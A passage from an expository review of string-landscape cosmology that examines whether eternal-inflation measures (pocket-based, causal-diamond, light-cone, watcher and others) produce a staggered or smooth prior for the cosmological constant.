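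She also solved a simplified version in which every upward jump has size 1,366c and every downward jump has size 566c. Her condition implies that the prediction fails when c is below about 10⁻⁶. At that value, the upward jumps are about 0.001, close to the threshold of 0.003 in the 2007 model. This suggests that the size of the upward jumps matters more than the size of the smallest jump in the landscape, at least for this kind of failure.

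### How reliable the favourable result is

If every jump is a multiple of c, so is every difference in Λ, and the landscape will almost certainly have no vacua in the anthropic range. The 2007 and 2008 papers therefore artificially shift the Λ of each vacuum to fill the gaps, but ignore the shifts when calculating transition rates.

This is a serious simplification in the 2007 model. In a real landscape, the differences in jump size that produce the shifts would also make the rates differ. The model leaves out this effect, so it cannot produce any staggering within a level. Olum and Schwartz-Perlov reply that the result survives if the abundances at each level are spread over the gap between that level and the next. Even then, no single vacuum could dominate strongly, because the next level has so many more vacua.

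The 2008 numbers allow a partial check of this reply. One more upward jump, with the downward jumps that go with it, adds about 21 to −ln P. At c = 0.01 the spread among routes is only about 2. At c = 0.001 it is about 35, so the extreme route with 20 upward jumps is more probable than the clumped route with 19. The reply therefore fails when staggering is a concern, though it holds when the prior is already flat.

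The favourable cases also involve very high energies. With c = 0.01 in the 2008 model, chains climb to a Λ of up to about 320 in reduced Planck units, about half the ordinary Planck density (defined with Newton's constant G rather than 8πG). The formulas for bubble nucleation treat gravity classically, and nobody knows whether they work at such densities.

Schwartz-Perlov answers that only the relative rates matter. If tunnelling is no longer suppressed, all available jumps should be about equally likely, as her calculation assumes. This is plausible, but she notes that the extra dimensions of string theory might expand without limit at such energies. Chains that climb too high would then never come back down, and she did not include this loss.

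Lower energies would make the calculation more reliable but would worsen the staggering. If supersymmetry kept all the jumps far below the Planck scale, for example, the exponents would be much larger and abundances would vary more.

### Giant leaps

All of these calculations allow only one flux or field to change at a time. Schwartz-Perlov and Vilenkin, and Schwartz-Perlov in her 2008 paper, justify this by citing *Coincident brane nucleation and the neutralization of Λ* (Garriga and Megevand, 2003). Garriga and Megevand argue that the usual tunnelling solution for several membranes at once may not exist, depending on how the membranes interact at short distances.

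In *Giant Leaps and Minimal Branes in Multi-Dimensional Flux Landscapes*, Brown and Dahlen (2010) reply that this result does not apply to landscapes like the Bousso-Polchinski model, because it concerns membranes that repel each other gravitationally, whereas membranes in a theory with extra dimensions attract each other at short range. The result also does not cover membranes that carry different kinds of charge.

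Their own argument starts from the tunnelling exponent without gravity, which is proportional to T⁴/(ΔΛ)³. Here T is the tension of the bubble wall and ΔΛ is the drop in Λ. If n membranes carry the same charge, their magnetic repulsion cancels their gravitational attraction and the total tension is n times that of one membrane. Membranes with different charges have no such repulsion. They bind together, and their total tension is only √n times that of one. For a vacuum with equal amounts of each flux and equal charges, the drop in Λ is still proportional to n, so

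B_n ∝ (√n)⁴/n³ = 1/n

Removing one unit from each of 50 fluxes at once has an exponent 50 times smaller than removing one unit from a single flux. Brown and Dahlen call such transitions giant leaps. The effect is weaker if the fluxes are components of one higher-dimensional field, as in Bousso and Polchinski's original construction. With 35 fluxes on a seven-dimensional torus, a single flat membrane can remove one unit from at most 21 of them.

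Gravity limits the effect further. The 1/n rule is exact for decays from Λ = 0 and nearly right for low and intermediate Λ, but single steps are fastest from high Λ. *Bubbles of Nothing and the Fastest Decay in the Landscape* (2010) gives a fuller calculation in a six-dimensional model, including gravity and thick bubble walls. It confirms that with many kinds of flux, giant leaps are fastest from almost all starting points, though single steps can be fastest near the top of the landscape. With only one kind of flux, single steps are fastest, which overturns the thin-wall result in Brown and Dahlen's *Small Steps and Giant Leaps in the Landscape* (2010).

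The single-step assumption therefore looks doubtful for flux landscapes at low Λ, which is a particular problem for the 2006 calculation. The dominant vacuum in that calculation has one unit of each of seven fluxes with similar charges, the kind of state from which giant leaps are most effective. Including giant leaps would shorten that vacuum's lifetime, and a different vacuum might become dominant.

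The models of 2007 and 2008 are less vulnerable to giant leaps. Their fields do not affect one another, so nothing binds the walls together. If n fields switch at once, the tension and the drop in Λ should both be proportional to n. The exponent then grows as n⁴/n³ = n, so single steps are fastest. The favourable cases also involve chains with very high peaks, where single steps tend to be fastest even in flux landscapes. But these models are meant to represent the string landscape, where fluxes distinguish many of the vacua, so giant leaps could still change the answer there.

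It is not obvious whether leaps would make the abundances of vacua more or less uneven. Leaps might reach the anthropic range by chains with lower peaks, which would make abundances more sensitive to the details of each chain. They would also add many new routes to each vacuum, which might even out the differences. Brown and Dahlen point out that leaps from just above Λ = 0 can also pass over the habitable vacua. This would make habitable bubbles rarer but not eliminate them, and Brown and Dahlen consider the consequences for anthropic explanations unclear.

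*Small Vacuum Energy and Tunneling in a Modified Bousso-Polchinski Model* (Halverson, Khoury and Long, 2026) strengthens the case for giant leaps but does not settle their effect on the prior. Halverson, Khoury and Long study a model closer to string theory, in which adding flux lowers Λ from a positive starting value, and find that giant leaps always dominate downward decays. But "always" may be too strong, because their calculation leaves out gravity, and in Brown and Dahlen's work gravity makes single steps fastest from high Λ. They did not calculate bubble abundances, and they leave the consequences for measures and for the observed value of Λ to future work.

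## Whether a different measure removes the problem

All the results so far depend on the pocket-based measure. In 2007 Bousso and Yang argued that this measure causes the staggering and that a different measure avoids it in the same kind of landscape. They wrote that if the staggering persisted in the full string landscape, it would rule out either the landscape or the pocket-based measure, and they thought it more conservative to give up the measure.

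Their alternative was the causal-diamond measure, which Bousso proposed in 2006. It counts only events in the region that a single worldline can send signals to and receive signals from. Freivogel traces the motivation to black holes, where applying semiclassical gravity to regions that cannot communicate with each other led to the false conclusion that black holes destroy information.

### Two measures that differ in their starting point

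A worldline that starts in a vacuum with positive Λ passes through a chain of vacua until it enters a terminal one. In the causal-diamond measure, the probability P_i of vacuum i is the expected number of times that the worldline enters it. If T_ij is the fraction of decays of vacuum j that lead to i, and P_j^start is the probability of starting in j, then

P_i = Σ_j T_ij (P_j^start + P_j)

The decay rates themselves do not appear, so it makes no difference how long a vacuum lasts, whereas in the pocket-based measure the longest-lived vacuum dominates.

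Bousso and Yang nevertheless proved that the pocket-based measure is a special case of this equation. Let κ_j be the total decay rate of vacuum j. The pocket-based abundance is p_i = Σ κ_ij s_j, and because s is an eigenvector of the transition matrix, this sum equals (κ_i − q)s_i for every recyclable vacuum. Hence κ_j s_j = p_j + q s_j, and since κ_ij = T_ij κ_j,

p_i = Σ_j T_ij (q s_j + p_j)

Dividing by q gives the causal-diamond equation with P^start = s. Almost all of s is in the dominant vacuum, so the pocket-based measure gives the same abundances as a worldline that starts there. Bousso and Yang stress that the dominant vacuum would be a very unnatural starting point for their own measure, and they use the result only to identify the cause of the staggering.

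### The entropy argument and the reply to it

Bousso and Yang estimated the Shannon entropy of the pocket-based abundances, S = −Σ p ln p, to show that staggering is general. The quantity exp(S) is an effective number of vacua. It equals N if N vacua are equally likely and is close to 1 if a single vacuum dominates. They argued that exp(S) must be far larger than 10¹²⁰ for some of these vacua to have a Λ as small as ours.

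They first ignored upward jumps. Suppose that a worldline can make D downward jumps before it reaches terminal vacua, that all J fluxes are equally likely to change at each jump, and that no two chains lead to the same vacuum. These assumptions exaggerate the entropy, but it still satisfies

S < ln D + ½(D + 1) ln J

Starting from the dominant vacuum, D is most likely 1, so exp(S) is at most J, which is 250 in a landscape with 250 fluxes. Even D = 3 gives only about 190,000.

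Upward jumps add little entropy because they are so improbable. If a fraction ε of the probability goes upward and then spreads evenly over all N vacua of the landscape, it adds about ε ln(N/ε) to the entropy. For N = 10⁵⁰⁰, this is only about 10⁻⁷ even for ε as large as 10⁻¹⁰. Bousso and Yang concluded that higher orders of the calculation cannot solve the staggering problem for the pocket-based measure.

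Olum and Schwartz-Perlov replied that this is the wrong entropy. Nearly all the probability in the calculation belongs to terminal vacua just below the dominant one, which contain no observers. They proposed first weighting each vacuum by n_obs, then requiring only that S be much larger than 1, so that observers could find themselves in many different vacua.

The paper's own model shows why the stricter test fails. The dominant vacuum can decay to 800 terminal vacua at equal rates, so exp(S) without weighting is about 800. Yet with a jump size of 1, the model reproduces the usual anthropic prediction, and evaluating its formulas with the observer weighting gives an S of about 20, equivalent to several hundred million equally likely vacua. With a jump size of 0.001, the prediction fails because a single vacuum typically has almost all the observers, and S is close to zero.

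The reply seems right about which probabilities matter, but it counts only observers in galaxies. Bousso and Yang had warned that most observers might instead be rare fluctuations, called Boltzmann brains, in a vacuum with a much larger Λ. A vacuum with positive Λ has a temperature T proportional to its expansion rate, and an object of mass M appears by chance at a rate proportional to exp(−M/T). This rate is extremely small, but so is the rate of upward jumps from the dominant vacuum, and every habitable bubble requires at least one such jump.

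In the two small models of 2006, the warning does not apply to the dominant vacuum. Its Λ is 0.075 in the flux model and 0.0019 in the field model, which gives horizons of about 6 and 40 Planck lengths. Both are more than 17 orders of magnitude smaller than a proton, so no observer could fit inside. The warning would apply to a dominant vacuum with a very small Λ. If its horizon were a metre in radius, for example, a one-kilogram fluctuation would be suppressed by about exp(−10⁴³) and an upward jump by about exp(−10⁷⁰), so Boltzmann brains would vastly outnumber ordinary observers.

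The pocket-based measure also has a problem with Boltzmann brains. Bousso, Freivogel and Yang (2008), in *Properties of the scale factor measure*, point out that its usual second step, counting observers per unit of matter, gives infinitely many Boltzmann brains in any eternally inflating vacuum that can produce them. This is a strong objection to the measure, but it is unrelated to staggering and would apply equally to a flat prior.

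### What the causal-diamond simulation found

Bousso and Yang also simulated the causal-diamond measure in a Bousso-Polchinski landscape large enough to contain the observed Λ. Their main model has 250 fluxes, charges between about 0.015 and 0.045, and Λ_bare = −0.5. About 10¹²¹ of its vacua have a positive Λ no larger than the observed value.

Bousso and Yang started 7,000 worldlines in vacua with Λ between 0.8 and 1.4. At each step, the program chose the next vacuum at random, according to the relative decay rates, and it recorded the last vacuum with positive Λ in each chain. Probably none of these vacua had a Λ near the observed value, so they estimated indirectly how many vacua have one. They found how often each flux took each value, calculated the entropy of these 250 distributions, and scaled the result to the narrow band around the observed Λ.

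By this estimate, typical worldlines can reach about 10⁸⁰ of the 10¹²¹ vacua. Many of these vacua differ only in the signs of their fluxes and so have the same Λ, which leaves about 10²² distinct values. That is still more than enough to explain the observed Λ.

The method does not calculate the probability of any individual vacuum. It also treats the fluxes as independent, which Bousso and Yang justify by noting that each flux's decay rate depends on the others only through the total Λ. The margin of 22 orders of magnitude leaves plenty of room for error. Other versions of the model had less room, and one failed:

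| Number of fluxes | Λ_bare | Distinct values of Λ up to the observed one | Expected number that worldlines reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | −0.5 | 10⁶⁰ | 10²² |
| 200 | −0.6 | 10³⁹ | 10¹⁶ |
| 150 | −1.0 | 10²⁴ | 10¹³ |
| 200 | −0.4 | 10²⁴ | 10⁻¹² |

The last two landscapes start with the same number of values, but in one of them decays almost never lead to a vacuum with a Λ like ours. A measure can therefore avoid staggering and still fail to explain the observed Λ.

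The main model succeeds because its chains are long. A worldline that starts near Λ = 1 makes on the order of 100 downward jumps before it reaches a terminal vacuum. At high Λ the tunnelling exponents differ by only a few units, so many jumps are reasonably likely. With D = 100 and J = 250, the entropy formula gives an upper limit of about 10¹²³ vacua, compared with 250 for a start in the dominant vacuum. The real number is lower because chains merge and some jumps are faster than others. The entropy remained large when Bousso and Yang turned off upward jumps, and they argue that even a single starting vacuum would be enough if it had a typical, high Λ.

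The result depends on that high starting value. Bousso and Yang assumed that the initial probability depends only on Λ and favours large values, and they gave two reasons. First, if all vacua are equally likely, most worldlines start high because most vacua have a high Λ. Second, the "tunnelling proposal" of quantum cosmology gives a starting vacuum a probability proportional to exp(−24π²/Λ). The details hardly matter for starting values above about 0.8, but Bousso and Yang acknowledge that there is no accepted theory of initial conditions. They also allowed only one flux to change at a time, an assumption that Brown and Dahlen later disputed.

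### The equivalence that brings back the dominant vacuum

Two years later, Bousso found a reason to start the causal diamond in the dominant vacuum after all. Bousso (2009), in *Complementarity in the Multiverse*, defined a new clock for the whole multiverse, called light-cone time. One sends out a family of worldlines from an initial region of space. For any later event, ε is the volume of the initial region whose worldlines eventually enter the event's future, meaning everything that a signal from the event could reach. The light-cone time of the event is

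t = −(1/3) ln ε

Later events have smaller futures, so t increases and can serve as a cutoff, like proper time or scale-factor time. Bousso showed that for a broad class of regions this cutoff gives the same relative probabilities as the causal-diamond measure. Bousso and Yang (2009), in *Global-Local Duality in Eternal Inflation*, then proved the equivalence for any eternally inflating universe.

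The proof starts from the fact that an event lies in the past of a worldline exactly when the worldline enters the event's future. If one draws a causal patch (the past of a whole worldline, which differs from the diamond only at the earliest times) around every worldline in the family, the fraction of patches that contain an event is therefore proportional to ε. Patches give exponentially less weight to later events, while the global count weights all events before the cutoff equally. This difference cancels in ratios if every kind of event becomes more frequent at the same rate. That happens once eternal inflation has settled into its late-time behaviour, so the worldlines must start with the late-time mix of vacua, which is almost entirely the longest-lived vacuum.

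Bousso notes in a footnote that this start would change the 2007 analysis, which assumed a start near the Planck scale. Bousso and Yang had called staggering a very general feature of the pocket-based measure in 2007. In their 2009 proof paper, they listed it as a potential problem for both the light-cone cutoff and the cutoff in scale-factor time. They also cited work by Schwartz-Perlov and her collaborators as showing that staggering is absent for some reasonable parameters, and wrote that it remained to be seen whether the string landscape has such parameters. Schwartz-Perlov (2013), in *Phenomenology of the Watcher measure in the Bousso-Polchinski landscape*, adds that the pocket-based measure, as she and Vilenkin applied it, is equivalent to the light-cone cutoff. The dependence on jump size therefore carries over directly to that cutoff.

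The theorem does not require starting in the dominant vacuum. *The Multiverse Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2011) treats the causal diamond as the more fundamental of the two descriptions and notes that they are equivalent only for that start. One could keep the high-energy start of 2007, which can avoid staggering, and give up the global counterpart. But the causal-diamond measure could then no longer take its initial conditions from the global picture, and Bousso presents the equivalence as an answer to critics who objected that the measure needs a separate theory of those conditions.

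The scale-factor cutoff has the same difficulty. Bousso and colleagues showed that, where space is expanding, it is equivalent to counting events within a small fixed volume around a worldline that starts in the longest-lived vacuum. To predict Λ, they assumed that the prior is flat after averaging over intervals of about 10⁻¹³⁰. If it is not, they wrote, the landscape cannot solve the cosmological constant problem and the scale-factor measure is ruled out. They noted that one could instead define the measure by the single-worldline version and start the worldline near the Planck scale, which would avoid staggering but have the same drawback as before.

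In his 2011 review, Freivogel concluded that the light-cone and scale-factor cutoffs were the main proposals still compatible with observation. Both amount to following a worldline that starts in the most stable vacuum with positive Λ. Under the leading measures of the time, whether staggering occurred therefore depended on the landscape itself.

Later work has approached it in the same way. *Eternal Inflation in Swampy Landscapes* takes a staggered distribution as given and asks how many vacua would be enough to average it out. It estimates the number of vacua with our particle physics in a range ΔΛ as

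N_SM ~ ΔΛ × f_SM × N_dS

where N_dS is the number of vacua with positive Λ and f_SM is the fraction of them with our particle physics. The paper calls this estimate somewhat naive. The total it requires is much smaller than 10⁵⁰⁰, so the prediction could survive even if string theory allows far fewer vacua with positive Λ than physicists usually assume.

### Measures that populate the landscape from above

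Volume-weighted measures give more weight to vacua that expand quickly, so the vacuum with the highest Λ outgrows all the others and becomes the source of all vacua with lower Λ. Andrei Linde's *Sinks in the Landscape, Boltzmann Brains, and the Cosmological Constant Problem* suggests that such a measure may give a staggered distribution if there are few vacua, but that with 10⁵⁰⁰ or more the distribution can be quite smooth and may be flat in the anthropic range.

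Clifton, Shenker and Sivanandam (2007), in *Volume Weighted Measures of Eternal Inflation in the Bousso-Polchinski Landscape*, worked this out for a flux landscape and found a smooth, approximately constant distribution of Λ. The abundances of individual vacua are still extremely unequal. The abundance of a vacuum is the product of the rates of all the jumps that lead to it, each divided by three times the expansion rate of the highest vacuum. Every slow jump therefore lowers the abundance, whereas in the pocket-based measure a slow jump has little effect if its competitors are equally slow. The fastest chains of jumps repeatedly reduce the same flux. As a result, 99.9999% of the selected vacua lie on a fraction of about 10⁻²³ of the surface of the anthropic shell, and each has one flux much larger than the rest.

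These inequalities do not undermine the prediction, because the favoured patch still contains plenty of vacua with closely spaced values of Λ. However, Clifton and colleagues treated the fluxes as continuous, which would hide any jumps in abundance between individual vacua. The measure also favours vacua that decay quickly. For reasonable parameters, if observers need 10 billion years to appear, a typical observer's vacuum should last only about 12 billion years in total.

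The watcher measure is meant to remove the dependence on initial conditions without relying on upward jumps. Garriga and Vilenkin (2012), in *Watchers of the multiverse*, assume that a collapsing vacuum with negative Λ bounces and turns into some other vacuum instead of ending in a singularity. A worldline can then continue forever, and the probability of an event is the frequency with which this eternal "watcher" encounters it. The starting point doesn't affect the probabilities because the watcher visits every vacuum infinitely often.

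What happens after a collapse takes over the role of the initial conditions. If Q_i is the probability that a collapsing region turns into vacuum i, and upward jumps are negligible, Schwartz-Perlov finds that the frequency of visits to a vacuum with positive Λ is

X_i = ξQ_i + Σ_j T_ij X_j

where ξ is the total frequency of visits to collapsing vacua and the sum runs over parents with higher Λ. She applied this to the grid of nine vacua from the 2006 paper, with both fluxes equally likely to decay. If every collapse leads to vacuum 9, the highest, then vacuum 5 is twice as common as vacua 3 and 7. If collapses lead to all six positive-Λ vacua equally often, the ratio falls to 10/7. But if every collapse leads to vacuum 5, the watcher can reach the others only by jumping upward, and the extreme ratios of the pocket-based measure return.

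Schwartz-Perlov calls the last case unlikely and unmotivated, and it would require almost no collapses to lead to high-energy vacua. Even if only one in 10⁵⁰ did, the long downward chains from those vacua would far outweigh upward jumps that are suppressed by hundreds of orders of magnitude. Garriga and Vilenkin also expect the high energy density near the bounce to lift the fields over the barriers between vacua, which makes a wide range of outcomes plausible. If collapses do restart at high energy, Schwartz-Perlov expects the same predictions as in the 2007 causal-diamond simulation.

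The bounce is a conjecture, since no established theory describes what happens at such densities, and nobody has a unique way to calculate the Q_i. Schwartz-Perlov writes that if physicists could calculate them with confidence, the watcher measure would be strongly preferable to a causal diamond whose starting point has to be assumed.
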